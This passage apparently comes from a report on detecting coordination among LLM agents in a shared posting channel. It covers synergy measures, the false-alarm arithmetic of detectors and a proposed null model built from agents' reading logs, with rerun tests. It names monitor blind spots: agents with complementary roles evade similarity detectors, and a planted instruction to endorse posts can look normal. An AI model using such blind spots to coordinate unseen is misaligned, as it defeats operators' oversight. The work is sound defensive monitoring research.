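A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do. In an extreme case, two agents answer yes or no at random, and the outcome depends only on whether they agree. The two answers together determine the outcome, even though neither alone helps predict it.

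Two ways of shuffling the data show where such a pattern comes from. One mixes up the agents' identities, which destroys any stable roles. The other shifts each agent's record in time by a different amount, which preserves each agent's own rhythm but breaks the alignment between agents. Two agents that only post at regular intervals would score about the same after the shift, while two that respond to each other's changes would score lower.

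On this measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The strong evidence came from combining 600 groups. An operator normally has one channel to judge, so the measure in this form would be of little use as an alarm.

A second measure was how well sets of three agents predicted the group's next error. Prediction was clearly above chance only when the prompt gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. The agents exchanged no messages, so a positive result does not show that agents communicated. They can also adjust to one another through shared feedback.

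*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) highlights another of Riedl's findings, that a common aim and complementary roles predicted success only in combination. Detectors that look for similar posts would tend to miss this kind of coordination because each agent does something different.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a channel has 10,000 threads, of which 10 are coordinated. A detector that catches 95% of coordinated threads and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag, on average, 9.5 coordinated threads and 499.5 others, so only 1.9% of its flags are right. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the 509 flags take 85 hours. Moltbook received about 10,000 posts a day in October, so a single day's posts could require this much checking.

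Better detection hardly helps. Catching all ten threads would raise the share of correct flags to 2.0%. Fewer false alarms help a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Published tests can hide this problem because coordination is common in them. More than three-quarters of the CASPIAN scenarios were attacks. With 79% detection and 5% false alarms, about 98% of flags on those scenarios would be correct, compared with only 1.6% among the 10,000 threads.

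Showing that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless threads. If it raises no alarm in n of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless threads with no false alarms. CASPIAN's 169 harmless scenarios, each run in four frameworks, give 676 runs, which could at best demonstrate a rate of 0.4%.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Two detectors with the rates in the first example would both flag about 9 coordinated threads and 25 others. But a faulty page that makes agents post similar claims also makes them post at similar times, so detectors of similar wording and similar timing are likely to fail on the same threads.

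### A null model built from the agents themselves

An operator could reduce false alarms by working out what its own agents would do without coordination. The procedure proposed below combines methods already described, but nobody has yet shown that the combination works.

First, the operator logs everything each agent reads, including posts, documents and tool results, and when the agent reads it, so nobody has to guess what it was exposed to. The log also records each agent's model, prompt and schedule.

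The operator then measures the adoption curve for each type of agent, using real posts from the channel and including the case of no exposure. The operator should also show the same message to agents of the same type in parallel, to measure how often they make the same choice. The 100-agent example showed how badly a null model can fail without that information.

The next step is a simulation that keeps the real reading times and shared documents and draws each agent's decision from its measured curve. Agents that tend to decide alike must also do so in the simulation. Posting rates should come from the log, because prompts control them poorly. In TeleTwin, small changes in prompt wording made the share of forwarded messages range from 2% to 24%, when the real share was about 10%.

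The simulation should run in two versions. In each, the operator compares the real thread's reach, depth, duration and number of messages per agent with the simulated values. In the first version, agents respond to shared sources but not to one another, so an unusual thread suggests that the agents influenced one another. In the second, they also respond to one another's posts as their curves predict. A thread that is still unusual has spread in a way that the agents' ordinary habits do not explain.

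In the server room example, how unusual the thread is depends on what the agents had read and whether they decide independently. Suppose an agent repeats the database claim with probability 0.9 after reading the faulty page, and with probability 0.05 after reading only one colleague's post. If all seven later agents had read the page, the chance that all of them would repeat the claim is at least 48%, so the thread is unremarkable. If each had read only the first post, the chance is less than one in a billion if they decide independently, and 5% if copies of the model always decide alike.

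Before relying on the null model, the operator should test it on quiet periods, when about 1% of harmless threads should fall in the model's most extreme 1%. The operator can then plant coordinated campaigns to measure how much coordination the model detects. A comparison can look rigorous even when only one result is possible, as happened with the wiki permutation test.

For threads that remain suspicious, the operator reruns the agents without the suspected message, or without the whole group of posts if many repeat the claim. If 60% of runs adopt the claim with the message and 20% without it, about 20 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 runs of each.

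Measuring the curves takes most of the computation. Testing ten types of agent at ten levels of exposure with 20 kinds of message, and running 200 trials of each combination, requires 400,000 model calls, which the operator has to repeat when a model or prompt changes. Simulations that use the curves need only simple arithmetic, while calling the model for every decision takes much more computation. TeleTwin's 100 agents needed up to a minute on one high-end processor for each simulated hour, so 1,000 simulations of a six-hour thread could take 100 hours. Complete reading logs also take up storage and may contain private data.

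The procedure can miss an order if the agents are already following it when the operator measures them. In the earlier example of an operator who tells 20 agents to endorse one account's posts, the measured curves would reflect that order, and the simulation would treat the resulting cascade as normal. The operator should therefore also measure agents with the approved prompts and compare the two sets of curves.

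If the operator deletes only such an instruction from the agents' prompts, reruns them, and they stop endorsing the posts, the instruction caused the endorsements. The result does not show why somebody wrote the instruction, since an approved emergency procedure and a plan to spread false alarms could use the same words.
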